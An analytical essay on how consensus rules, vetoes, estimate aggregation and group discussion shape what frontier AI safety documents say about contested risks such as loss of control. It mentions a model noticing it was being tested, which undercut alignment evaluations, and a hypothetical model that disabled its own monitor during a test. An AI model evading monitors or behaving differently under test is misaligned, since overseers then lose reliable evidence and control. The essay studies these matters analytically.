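# What Consensus-Seeking Deliberation Can and Cannot Produce for Frontier AI Safety

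## What consensus means and when a risk counts as dropped

In consensus-seeking deliberation, the members of a group discuss a draft and revise it until enough of them accept it under the group's own rule. Many of the documents that guide policy on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) come from such groups, including scientific panels, technical standards committees, and governments meeting at summits. A group that has to agree can always end a dispute over a sentence by deleting the sentence, so these groups may tend to drop the risks that their members dispute, that would be expensive to address, or that would do the most damage. Checking whether they do requires defining "consensus", because people use the word for several different arrangements, and "dropped", because a risk can be missing from a document when nobody ever disagreed about it.

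Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Experts disagree widely about one of its risks, loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. To escape control, a system would need the capabilities to defeat oversight, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible result. Others expect that AI will never gain the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring would catch the dangerous behaviour in time.

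### Six arrangements with one name

Unanimity is the strictest form of consensus. Every member must accept the text, so any one of them can block it, as a single juror can block a verdict in a US federal criminal trial. States often use a softer version. In UN usage, adopting a text "by consensus" means adopting it without a vote, and a government with reservations can let it through. The General Assembly adopted the resolution creating its scientific panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations.

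Standards bodies require less. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in an online vocabulary of technical terms, gives their shared definition as general agreement, with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important interest, reached by a process that tries to reconcile conflicting arguments. On a committee drafting an AI standard, a delegate who objects once and then lets the matter rest does not block a clause, but a major industry group that keeps objecting on substance may well block it. Rough consensus requires even less. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet protocols, a working group's chair can declare agreement despite a few remaining objections once the group has properly considered them.

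Other groups set a numerical threshold, such as the 90% agreement used for the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts who saw one another's answers and reasons between rounds, counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers lay within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% lay exactly on it. The 60% condition matters because, when the median is in the middle of the scale, three of the five options lie within one point of it. The survey applied this rule to questions about who is vulnerable and who is responsible. For the severity of each risk, it collected probability distributions and reported the averages and the spread, without setting a consensus threshold.

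Under "broad consensus", no member has to agree with every point. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the General Assembly created, issued its preliminary report on those terms. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, had described those terms in almost the same words but called them "majority consensus". Readers of such a report cannot tell which members doubted which sentence, or how many did.

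In a chair-led process, a chair or a small team consults widely and then decides. The *International AI Safety Report* works like this. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback. But the writers took up comments "where appropriate", and Yoshua Bengio, the chair, has ultimate responsibility. Strictly speaking, this is not consensus, yet *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the report as an example of work that maps existing consensus on AI risks and practices. According to its own disclaimer, however, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or any government.

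Bodies can also combine decision rules. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that the council approving the UN panel's reports aim for consensus and fall back on a two-thirds majority.

### Agreement about what

Two people can accept the same paragraph and still agree on very little. They may agree on facts, such as whether a model can detect that someone is testing it, or on values, such as how heavily to weigh a small chance of extinction against better medicine now. They may also agree only on wording, or only on what to do next. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) made a similar distinction between values, beliefs and preferences. They argued that people can differ over all three and still share a "meta-consensus", for example by accepting that a belief they reject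 is credible enough to be heard. This requires much less than agreeing that the belief is true, and it may be the only consensus achievable on a contested risk.

In disputes over whether AI threatens humanity's existence, people seem to disagree more about facts than about values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorted the roots of these disagreements by type. About 40% were differences in causal models (accounts of how one thing leads to another), and 26% were differences in forecasts. Only 11% were evaluative, although evaluative claims made up nearly 17% of the premises in the arguments. Better evidence could in principle narrow disagreements about facts, but much of this dispute concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

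Shared wording can hide a disagreement from both sides. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes two official definitions of loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", while the *International AI Safety Report* refers to systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". On a natural reading, only the EU definition covers a model that its developer cannot reliably steer but can still switch off. Senate Bill 53, a California statute, also covers loss of control, yet *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no adequate basis for a common definition in either the AI literature or other safety-critical industries.

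People can agree on what to do without agreeing on the reasons or the facts. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people back the same measure for different reasons, and proposed it for scholars divided between near-term and long-term worries about AI. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper about the role of a leading machine-learning conference, argues for agreeing on procedures when the facts are disputed. Its example is openly released models. Experts disagree about how much danger a release adds to what already exists, but many accept that this added ("marginal") risk is what should be measured.

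The documents themselves call for different mixtures of these agreements:

- Principles are short statements of what ought to happen, and rest mostly on shared values.
- Scientific assessments describe what researchers know and where they differ.
- Technical standards set out what an organisation must do, in enough detail for someone to check.
- Summit declarations are wording that governments can all put their names to. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, for instance, recognised that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI.
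- Research agendas list the questions that deserve money and effort.

A research agenda is probably the easiest of the five to agree on. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) circulated a draft of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* to more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, and revised it over several rounds to bring out "points of broad consensus". They describe much of this research as an "area of mutual interest", which rivals can share with little or no loss of competitive advantage, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. The agenda has a section on loss of control. But agreeing to study a risk doesn't commit anyone to delaying a product, and the same companies might view that risk quite differently if it appeared in a binding standard.

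### Contested, costly, high-stakes

A risk is contested when informed people disagree about whether it is real or how likely it is. A high-stakes risk would cause catastrophic or irreversible harm if it occurred, however unlikely it may be. A costly measure is a safeguard that puts a large burden on someone whose agreement the group needs. "Costly" describes the safeguard rather than the risk, so the same risk can have both costly safeguards and ones that impose little burden.

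Loss of control is a contested, high-stakes risk. Funding better tests of whether models evade oversight is cheap, while forbidding a company to deploy a model until it has proved that the model cannot evade oversight is very expensive. If a text keeps the tests but drops the prohibition, cost is a plausible reason, since the doubt about the risk is the same in both cases. This doesn't prove that cost was the reason, because a member may sincerely hold that thin evidence justifies research but not a ban.

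AI-assisted cyberattack is high-stakes and much less contested. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, made 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after using advanced models to look for flaws. Attackers can use the same ability against targets that may include critical infrastructure. As a safeguard, the models' developers restricted the strongest ones to selected partners, which means giving up customers.

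The risk of hijacking coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) is hardly contested either, since attacks on widely used agents have succeeded up to 84% of the time. A typical hijacking is not catastrophic, because people can repair the damage. But a thorough defence is costly because it restricts the capabilities that customers pay for.

The effect of AI on young workers is contested but not catastrophic. US data show relative employment declines among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, while Danish studies find almost no effect on hours, wages or hiring. The risk of AI-assisted biological attack is high-stakes, and the UN panel calls its actual extent poorly understood. The safeguards in the Singapore agenda include screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA, which would mostly burden DNA suppliers. If those suppliers have no seat in an AI negotiation, little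 of the burden falls on the parties who have to agree to the measure.

These other cases are needed because loss of control alone cannot show which explanation is right. When it disappears from a text, the reason could be its uncertainty, its severity or the cost of the proposed safeguard.

### The test

A risk counts as dropped only if someone proposed including it in a text and the group then omitted it, weakened its wording, or moved it to a footnote or an optional list. Even a grave risk doesn't count if nobody raised it. Changing "developers must halt training" to "developers should consider halting training" would count as weakening the wording.

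A topic's absence from a final text therefore does not by itself prove that members disagreed about it. The UN panel's report leaves out military AI because the General Assembly's resolution confines the panel to the non-military domain. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio's foreword explains that the team, after consultation, narrowed the scope to risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel. Neither case shows that members dropped a topic because they could not agree, but a disputed topic can also be excluded when the scope is set. States negotiated the UN resolution, and one of them may have proposed a wider mandate and lost. Finding out would require the drafts of the resolution as well as the panel's report.

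Three kinds of evidence can show that a group dropped a risk. Successive drafts show what changed and when, but seldom why. Participants can give reasons, but they remember selectively, and those who lost an argument have more reason to talk about it. A comparison, such as a private poll of the members before they deliberate or a second group working from the same material under a different rule, can show how the procedure affected the result, but it is less useful for explaining why the group cut a particular sentence.

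"Dropped" is a neutral term here, because a careful group may be right to leave out a weakly supported claim. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and the ability to self-replicate. Three raters judged whether each study measured the property at all, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold in real use. The team rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence and not a probability. They rated self-replication "speculative" because the only two studies of it had conflicting results. On that evidence, a drafter would have improved the text by removing a claim that models of mid-2025 could reliably replicate themselves.

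Dropping the risk itself is a different decision. No study in the set achieved high external validity, meaning confidence that a laboratory result carries over to the real world. Responsible researchers may never achieve it for the most dangerous properties, since nobody should release a self-replicating system as a test. Uuk and colleagues warn regulators against applying one evidence threshold to every type of risk, because the evidence for loss of control will tend to look less mature than the evidence for risks with simpler causes, even where the danger is comparable. Their grades also go out of date quickly. They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible" in systems up to mid-2025, and noted that more generous scoring could reverse the rating. Casper and colleagues report that when the testing organisation Apollo Research examined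 Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo concluded the results could not offer reliable evidence of alignment. Noticing a test is only one part of situational awareness, but a committee that had dropped the whole topic on the older evidence would have done so shortly before testers encountered this problem.

### Why groups seek agreement anyway

One benefit of agreement is legitimacy. A single author could keep every contested risk in a text and still influence no one. The UN panel's 40 members include scientists from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, and its preliminary report names loss of control among the prominent risks of misaligned AI. Opponents will find it hard to dismiss that statement as the agenda of one country or company. The effect depends on the panel's standing, and United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus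 for International Cooperation* ties the credibility of such panels to their independence and their ability to adapt as the technology changes.

Agreement also helps rivals coordinate. A company or country that adopts an expensive safeguard alone may lose ground to those that do not, and the UN panel argues that rapid international action on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom. But governments can make a joint declaration without first reaching global technical consensus. They issued the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, and the first full *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the same summit, did not appear until January 2025. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) therefore goes too far in treating such consensus as a prerequisite for any global commitment or declaration on AI harms.

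Consensus can also encourage uptake, because organisations that helped to settle a text have fewer grounds for ignoring it later. This matters because a standard cannot protect people if the main developers refuse to use it. But agreement does not guarantee action. Ziosi and colleagues have a separate category for problems where experts broadly agree but practice still falls short. The Singapore Consensus also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and calls for stronger incentives and accountability to get developers to use them.

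## Decision rules, vetoes and the default outcome

A group's decision rule filters a text before anyone has argued about it. Suppose someone proposes a sentence about loss of control, and each of the group's n members will accept it with probability p, whatever the others do. If the sentence needs at least k acceptances, the probability that it gets them is

$$P = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

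The term for each j is the probability that exactly j members accept. Under unanimity, k equals n, so only the last term remains and the probability is pⁿ.

The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members and does not require unanimity. If a group of that size did require it, a sentence that each member is 98% likely to accept would have about a 45% chance of adoption. At 95%, the chance would fall to about 13%. A draft with ten sentences of the 98% kind would keep only four or five on average, and in a group of 100 it would keep little more than one.

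Under a 90% threshold, like the one for the Asilomar AI Principles, a sentence passes with 36 acceptances out of 40. The table also shows a two-thirds majority, which requires 27.

| Chance that each member accepts | All 40 must accept | 36 must accept | 27 must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 45% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 13% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 1.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 8% | 98% |

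Lowering the threshold from unanimity to 90% lets a group keep sentences that only an occasional member would reject. It does little for sentences that a fifth of the field rejects, and statements about contested risks are likely to face that much opposition. To keep such risks in its text, a group needs a much lower threshold or wording that the doubters can also accept.

Real members don't decide independently, because they have read the same papers, they hear one another's objections, and some of them answer to the same government or employer. This usually makes unanimity more likely. If the 40 members formed eight blocs of five, and each bloc always decided as one, a sentence that each bloc had a 95% chance of accepting would pass 66% of the time, compared with 13% if all 40 members decided independently with the same 95% chance.

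Unanimity is also harder to reach when some members are much less likely to accept a sentence than others. Suppose 39 members are certain to accept it and one, whose main product it would delay, is certain to refuse. The average acceptance rate is 97.5%. If all 40 members independently accepted at that rate, the sentence would have a 36% chance of unanimous acceptance, but its actual chance is zero. For a costly measure, a single determined objector is probably more realistic, so the formula is better for comparing rules than for forecasting what a particular committee will do.

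### What a typical estimate hides

A group that cannot agree on a number may report a typical estimate, such as the median, instead. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that a given failure of an AI system leads to catastrophe. Seven say 0.1% and three say 20%. The median is 0.1%, while the mean is 6.1%, or about 60 times higher. If the three raised their estimates to 90%, the median would still be 0.1%.

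Voting has the same effect. If these ten vote on the sentence "the chance is at least 1%", it loses seven to three, because a majority vote in effect follows the median. Under a unanimity rule, the sentence passes only if the lowest of the ten estimates is at least 1%.

AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk are skewed in this way. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and answers ranged from 0% to 100% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a related question from a 2023 survey, which asked about the outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. In response, 38%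 put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10% or more. A report that said only that the typical researcher thinks extinction unlikely would be accurate, but it would omit how many put the odds at one in ten or worse.

The mean is the better guide when someone has to act and the high estimates may be right. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100. At a probability of 0.1%, the expected loss is 0.1 units, so the safeguard isn't worth buying. At the mean of 6.1%, the expected loss is 6.1 units, so it clearly is. The mean is exactly right if one of the two camps has the correct model of the danger, nobody can tell which, and there is a 70% chance that it is the larger camp. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 20%, or about 6.1%.

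But the mean would also be about 6.1% if nine experts said 0.1% and the tenth misread the question and said 60%. In a panel of ten, anyone who answers 100% guarantees a mean of at least 10%, while nobody can lower it nearly as much. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that ordinary random error also pushes an average of probabilities towards 50%, because the scale is compressed at its ends. An expert who believes 0.1% can err upwards by many percentage points but downwards by only a tenth of one. This asymmetry biases the mean upwards but not the median.

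Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back to a probability is a compromise, which gives about 0.5% for the panel split seven to three. But a single answer of exactly 0% makes the result zero, and some AI researchers do answer 0%. No formula can determine whether the three dissenters are well informed or careless. Someone has to ask them why they said 20%, and readers have no reason to ask if the text reports only the median.

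A narrow spread of estimates doesn't prove accuracy either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the researchers' question. Their median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Models learn from overlapping collections of text, so 241 of them probably supply far less evidence than 241 separate experts would. A committee that used the models' answers in place of the survey would lose the experts' lowest and highest estimates without having shown that either were wrong.

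### Who gains from a veto

A veto stops a decision, so its effect depends on what happens when the group decides nothing. If a company may release a model unless a safety board agrees to stop it, a board member with a veto can prevent the board from stopping the release. If the company needs the board's approval to release the model, the same member can use the veto to block the release.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) quantifies this with a model. Each of N people can take some action alone, and each wants to take it only if it would be good for everyone. Each person's estimate of the action's true value, V, is V plus a random error. When V is negative, a given person wrongly judges the action worthwhile with probability 1 − F(−V), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors. The probability that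 at least one of the N people does so is 1 − F(−V)^N.

If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, one person acting alone makes the mistake 16% of the time. With five people, the chance that at least one makes it is 58%. The action goes ahead too often because the most optimistic of the five estimates determines the outcome, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, twenty nations can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead and changes the climate for all of them.

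A five-member board that can restrict a release only by unanimous agreement has the same problem, since one optimist can let the release happen. Requiring unanimity for release gives the decision to the most pessimistic member instead. The table applies the model to both rules for a harmful release (value −1) and a beneficial one (value +1).

| | All five must agree to restrict | All five must agree to release |
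|---|---|---|
| Result if they disagree | Release | No release |
| Whose estimate decides | The most optimistic member's | The most pessimistic member's |
| Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | 58% | 0.01% |
| Chance that a beneficial release goes ahead | 99.99% | 42% |
| Example | Governments negotiating a joint ban | A go/no-go poll before a rocket launch |

In a launch poll, each team is asked whether it is ready, and any team can hold the rocket by answering "no go". Consensus works as a protection here because an engineer with an unresolved worry about a valve can stop the launch without persuading anyone else. In a negotiation over a joint ban, the worried party has to get every other party to agree.

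However, this protection also blocks many beneficial releases. Bostrom and colleagues treat vetoes as the same curse in reverse, because a group in which any member can block a good project will block too many of them. Under the table's assumptions, a simple majority of the five would let through 3% of harmful releases and 97% of beneficial ones. If the two kinds were equally common, requiring unanimity for release would beat a majority vote only if a harmful release did about 18 times as much damage as the loss of a beneficial one. That ratio is plausible for a release that might cause an irreversible catastrophe, but not for most software. Withholding a model that finds security flaws also keeps it from defenders who could use it.

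The model also assumes that everyone means well. A company on a release board might vote no to hold up a competitor, and pooling estimates would not correct for that. Bostrom and colleagues point out another problem, which is that some people cannot take an action because they thought it a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among the companies able to build a dangerous AI system would exclude those that had decided against building it, and so would be biased towards release. Whistleblowers are the hardest case for Bostrom and colleagues. If Daniel Ellsberg had deferred to the others who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, he would presumably have kept them secret. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone action better than its failures, and that the group whose opinion counts could include outsiders.

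Groups can sometimes change the default outcome before they agree on rules. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where they reached broad agreement on guidelines. During the pause, failing to agree meant waiting longer, so the scientists most eager to resume had the most reason to accept safeguards. The pause also required agreement, though scientists may well find a temporary halt easier to accept than permanent rules.

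The default can also change once a measure is in force. In *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the UN sanctions that followed Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions, but once they were in force, any permanent member could veto lifting them, so the power to block passed from the sceptics to the supporters. The convention on trade in endangered species has a milder version of this shift. Banning trade in a species and removing the ban both take two-thirds of the votes, so just over a third can keep a ban in place.

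An AI safeguard gains this protection only if it stays in force until the parties agree to remove it, as a binding standard might. An assessment that is written from scratch for each edition lacks this protection, because its writers must agree again each time to include a risk.

### The least enthusiastic party

The party that would bear the burden of a measure often has the most reason to veto it. In 1980 the political scientist Arild Underdal, writing about fisheries in the North-East Atlantic, formulated what he called the law of the least ambitious programme. According to this law, when states can act together only if every significant party agrees, and they consider a measure purely on its own merits, they will go no further than "measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". The law assumes that states choose according to the consequences they expect, and that each cares only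 about its own gains and losses.

If three governments are negotiating a compulsory testing period before companies may release a frontier model, and one would accept up to twelve weeks, another eight, and the last only two, Underdal's law predicts that they will agree on two. A group can lose a safeguard this way without anyone disputing the science. All three governments could have identical estimates of the danger, and the result would be the same if testing cost the reluctant government's companies more.

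These conditions are common. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures from a database of international environmental regimes, in which unanimity or consensus was the decision rule in practice in 79% of cases, although the formal rules specified it in only 47%. Negotiators evidently often seek everyone's agreement when they don't have to. This is a reason for caution about proposals to keep a majority vote as a fallback, such as the Oxford Martin proposal for the UN panel's reports. The fallback may still help even if nobody uses it, because a lone objector who knows the others could vote has less bargaining power.

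Underdal later narrowed his law of the least ambitious program to parties whose participation is indispensable. An agreement can go ahead without other parties, as the Kyoto Protocol on climate change did when it came into force after the United States had repudiated it. This exception may be small for frontier AI, because an agreement without the United States or China would leave out much of the development it was supposed to govern. Either country could therefore probably keep the agreement weak by refusing to join a stronger one.

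Side payments can raise that level. If each extra week of testing is worth €4 million to each of the two keener governments and costs the reluctant one €5 million, the two can pay it €6 million a week. All three then gain. Payments can also isolate a holdout. During the 1980s, the United Kingdom was the least ambitious party in negotiations over a European directive on large combustion plants, which required unanimous approval. Other members compensated Britain's former allies, and the British government, left on its own, eventually made concessions. But payments give every party a reason to exaggerate its reluctance.

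Issue linkage works similarly, but with concessions on another subject instead of money. A government might accept longer testing in return for access to advanced chips. This gets around the law, which covers only measures that the parties consider on their own merits. But linkage is dangerous when a risk is contested, because negotiators can also give up a safeguard in return for concessions on another subject.

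Giving parties different duties can reduce the burden on whoever objects most. The Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions targets for industrialised countries but not for developing ones. An AI agreement could likewise require the full testing period only for the most capable models, or give smaller developers longer to comply. This can preserve a strict rule that would otherwise be weakened to what the weakest party could meet. It protects people only if the exempt developers aren't the ones creating the danger. For frontier AI, an exemption based on a model's capabilities seems safer than one based on a developer's size or nationality.

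The order of votes can matter. Hovi and Sprinz describe two parties who both prefer either of two reforms to no reform, but one favours the ambitious version and the other the modest one. If the ambitious version comes up first, its opponent can reject it, confident that the modest one will pass next. If the modest version comes up first, the ambitious party can reject it, and the other side will then accept the ambitious version because the only alternative left is no reform. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore change the result even when everyone's preferences stay the same. Delay can have a similar effect in committees if one party can wait longer than the rest.

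### Voting on what others must know

Members may also vote against their own evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that when jurors vote strategically in this way, requiring unanimity to convict can produce high rates of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. The chance of convicting an innocent defendant may even rise with the size of the jury. These results contradict the usual view that a unanimity rule protects the innocent but frees more of the guilty.

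The same reasoning applies to a panel deciding whether to include a warning. Suppose the panel has 11 members, the warning is as likely to be true as false, and the members think a false warning is exactly as bad as a missing one. Each member has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. If including the warning requires a unanimous vote, one member's vote changes the result only when the other ten have all voted yes. A member whose own evidence points to "no" should therefore decide as if the other ten had voted yes. If those ten simply voted on their evidence, the odds that the warning is true would be about 2,000 to 1, even after counting the member's own contrary evidence, so the member should vote yes.

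All 11 members can reason this way, and once they do, a yes vote reveals less about that member's evidence. Voting settles at the point where members with contrary evidence are indifferent between yes and no, and in this example they vote yes about 81% of the time. The panel then includes 21% of false warnings and leaves out 48% of true ones. With a simple majority, members do best to vote on their own evidence, and both error rates are about 8%.

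If all 11 panel members voted honestly and a warning needed every vote, the panel would miss 98% of true warnings and include almost no false ones. Strategic voting under the same rule does not make the panel miss more true warnings. Members who vote yes against their own evidence partly offset a rule that is too strict, but they also let in false warnings. Requiring unanimity can therefore keep many real risks out of a risk document without ensuring that the risks left in are well founded.

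The result depends on assumptions that many committees don't meet. In the basic model, a jury that falls short of unanimity acquits, and the jurors don't talk. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) allows for mistrials and, separately, for limited communication. In either case, he finds general conditions under which jurors do best to vote honestly and unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule. When mistrials are possible, a lone juror can block a unanimous acquittal as well as a unanimous conviction, so a juror whose vote is decisive can no longer assume that everyone else voted guilty. Most drafting groups are closer to Coughlan's versions than to the basic model, since members talk and a disputed paragraph usually goes back for another draft.

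Talking helps only if members reveal what they know. Chen (2002) reports in *Judging the Jury Vote* that Feddersen thought unanimity doesn't promote discussion as well as some people had supposed. Experiments with laboratory juries have given the theory mixed support. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) observed strategic voting but fewer convictions of the innocent under unanimity than under majority rule. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* found less strategic voting than the theory predicts.

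In the model, all jurors also share the same aim and differ only in their evidence. Underdal's law much better describes the behaviour of a company that opposes a clause because of its cost, since that company isn't inferring anything from how others vote.

Jurors' evidence may not be independent either, which affects how much outsiders can infer from a unanimous result. Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, that acquitted the accused in a capital case if the judges voted unanimously to convict. In his model, somebody powerful may have captured the court, and a captured court always convicts unanimously, whatever the truth. Suppose there are 23 judges, each right 70% of the time, and a 5% chance of capture. If 22 vote to convict, the odds of guilt increase by a factor of more than 50 million. If all 23 do, the odds hardly change, because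 free judges would all agree so rarely that capture is by far the more likely explanation.

Few real panels are that extreme. Dewan's free judges vote on separate evidence, whereas experts who have spent months discussing a draft may agree because somebody persuaded them. Ordinary herding also leaves some information in the result, because the first opinions that people follow are right more often than not. Still, a reader who sees 40 signatures under a reassuring sentence should ask whether any of the 40 could have refused to sign, and with what consequences.

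A group can give its members a veto without counting every no vote as a veto. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) compares commonly used unanimous rules with majority voting in which members also have a veto. Under the second rule, a proposal passes if it wins a majority and nobody vetoes it, so a member can vote no without blocking it. The paper shows that this rule leaves some members better off than unanimous rules do, and none worse off. On an AI panel, someone who found the evidence for a risk thin could vote against a sentence about that risk without blocking it. The rule does not stop a company from using its veto to avoid an expensive safeguard.

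## What group discussion does to information and minority opinion

Voting models usually take the members' evidence as given, but real committees talk before they decide. One reason to assemble experts from several laboratories and disciplines is that each knows things the others don't. If they pooled everything they knew, they might find good grounds for a warning that no member could have justified alone. Psychologists have studied this pooling since the 1980s and have found that groups are bad at it.

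### Facts that only one member knows

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student body president. Each candidate had four bad points, but A was the best, with eight good points and four neutral ones, while B and C each had four good and eight neutral. In 18 groups, every member read the complete profiles, and 83% of those groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and each had a different pair, so the four together still knew all eight. Only 18% of these groups chose A, although the instructions had warned everyone that other members might have information they lacked.

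Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile, in which the facts that everybody knows favour one option but the full set of facts favours another. Discussion made the students' choices slightly worse. Where everyone's partial information favoured B, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards, and support for A, the better option, fell from 25% to 20%.

Later experiments have repeated this result many times. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had all the information (reported in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*). They also found that groups that pooled more of their unique facts decided better, with a correlation of 0.56 (cited in Nicholson, Hopthrow and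 colleagues, 2021, *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'*). Even when Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008, *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*) paid people for choosing the best candidate, groups found that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

These experiments show that groups can miss what their members collectively know, but not how often real committees do. The experimenters arranged the facts so that pooling them would reverse the first impression. In an ordinary committee, the facts that only one member knows may just as easily support what everyone already thinks. Stasser and Titus also defined the "best" candidate only as the one the group's combined information supported. A panel on AI could pool everything its members know and still be wrong, because nobody yet has the decisive fact.

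### How a fact gets lost

The first cause is arithmetic. If m members know a fact, and each independently has probability r of raising it, the chance that the group hears it at all is

$$1-(1-r)^{m}$$

If each member of a 12-person committee independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to only one member comes up 30% of the time, and a fact known to all 12 comes up almost 99% of the time. Adding members widens this gap, because more people could mention the shared fact while the unshared one still depends on a single person.

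The second cause is advocacy. People more easily remember facts that support their current preference, and they expect one another to argue for what they prefer. In a hidden profile, nearly everyone starts out preferring the wrong option, so the people who hold the facts that would correct the mistake have little wish to mention them.

Groups tend to spend less time on facts that only one member knows than on facts they all share. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports that groups mentioned 79% of their shared facts and 55% of their unshared ones. Once a fact had been mentioned, groups repeated it 2.2 times on average if it was shared and 1.8 times if it was unshared. Sticking to familiar information also brings social approval. In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, people thought better of a partner who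 mentioned information confirming their own preference.

Groups can also skip the facts and bargain over conclusions. In one group that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues filmed, the members compared preferences, found that they agreed, and stopped without exchanging any information. Nicholson and colleagues report an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 40% of groups solved a hidden profile if they exchanged facts before preferences, but only 7% if they stated their preferences first. Faulmüller and colleagues calculated that almost half of groups would still fail even if members shared every fact, because people give more weight to facts that support the view they already hold.

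In AI safety, the fact that only one member knows may be the evidence of a danger. A panel of 12 might be considering a sentence that says monitoring usually catches models that try to evade oversight. All 12 have read the published studies, in which monitors did well, but one member also works at a company where an unreleased model disabled its monitor during a test. That member may well mention the incident, since it is more memorable than a fictional candidate's views on dormitory rules. But the member may also be under a duty of confidentiality, which the students were not, and nobody else can confirm or repeat the story. If the incident never comes up, the panel keeps the reassuring sentence without a dispute, and because nobody proposed a warning that was rejected, the successive drafts don't show what the panel missed.

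Some remedies take little effort. Groups do better when members know in advance who has expertise in what, and when they have to rank every option rather than pick one. Nicholson and colleagues tried an exercise similar to a "premortem", in which a group imagines that its decision has gone badly wrong and explains why. In a hiring task, it improved both the exchange of information and the decisions. In an earlier experiment they cite, making groups answerable to an outside audience improved neither, so publishing a panel's report may not by itself make its members share more information.

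In *The Impact of Group Size on the Discovery of Hidden Profiles*, Tausczik and Huang studied online discussions with up to 32 participants and found that people in medium-sized groups did best. Larger groups shared more facts but had more trouble clearing up misunderstandings. A panel of 40 may therefore pool information better if it splits into working groups than if it does everything together, provided that each working group includes the people with the relevant evidence.

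### Real and assigned dissent

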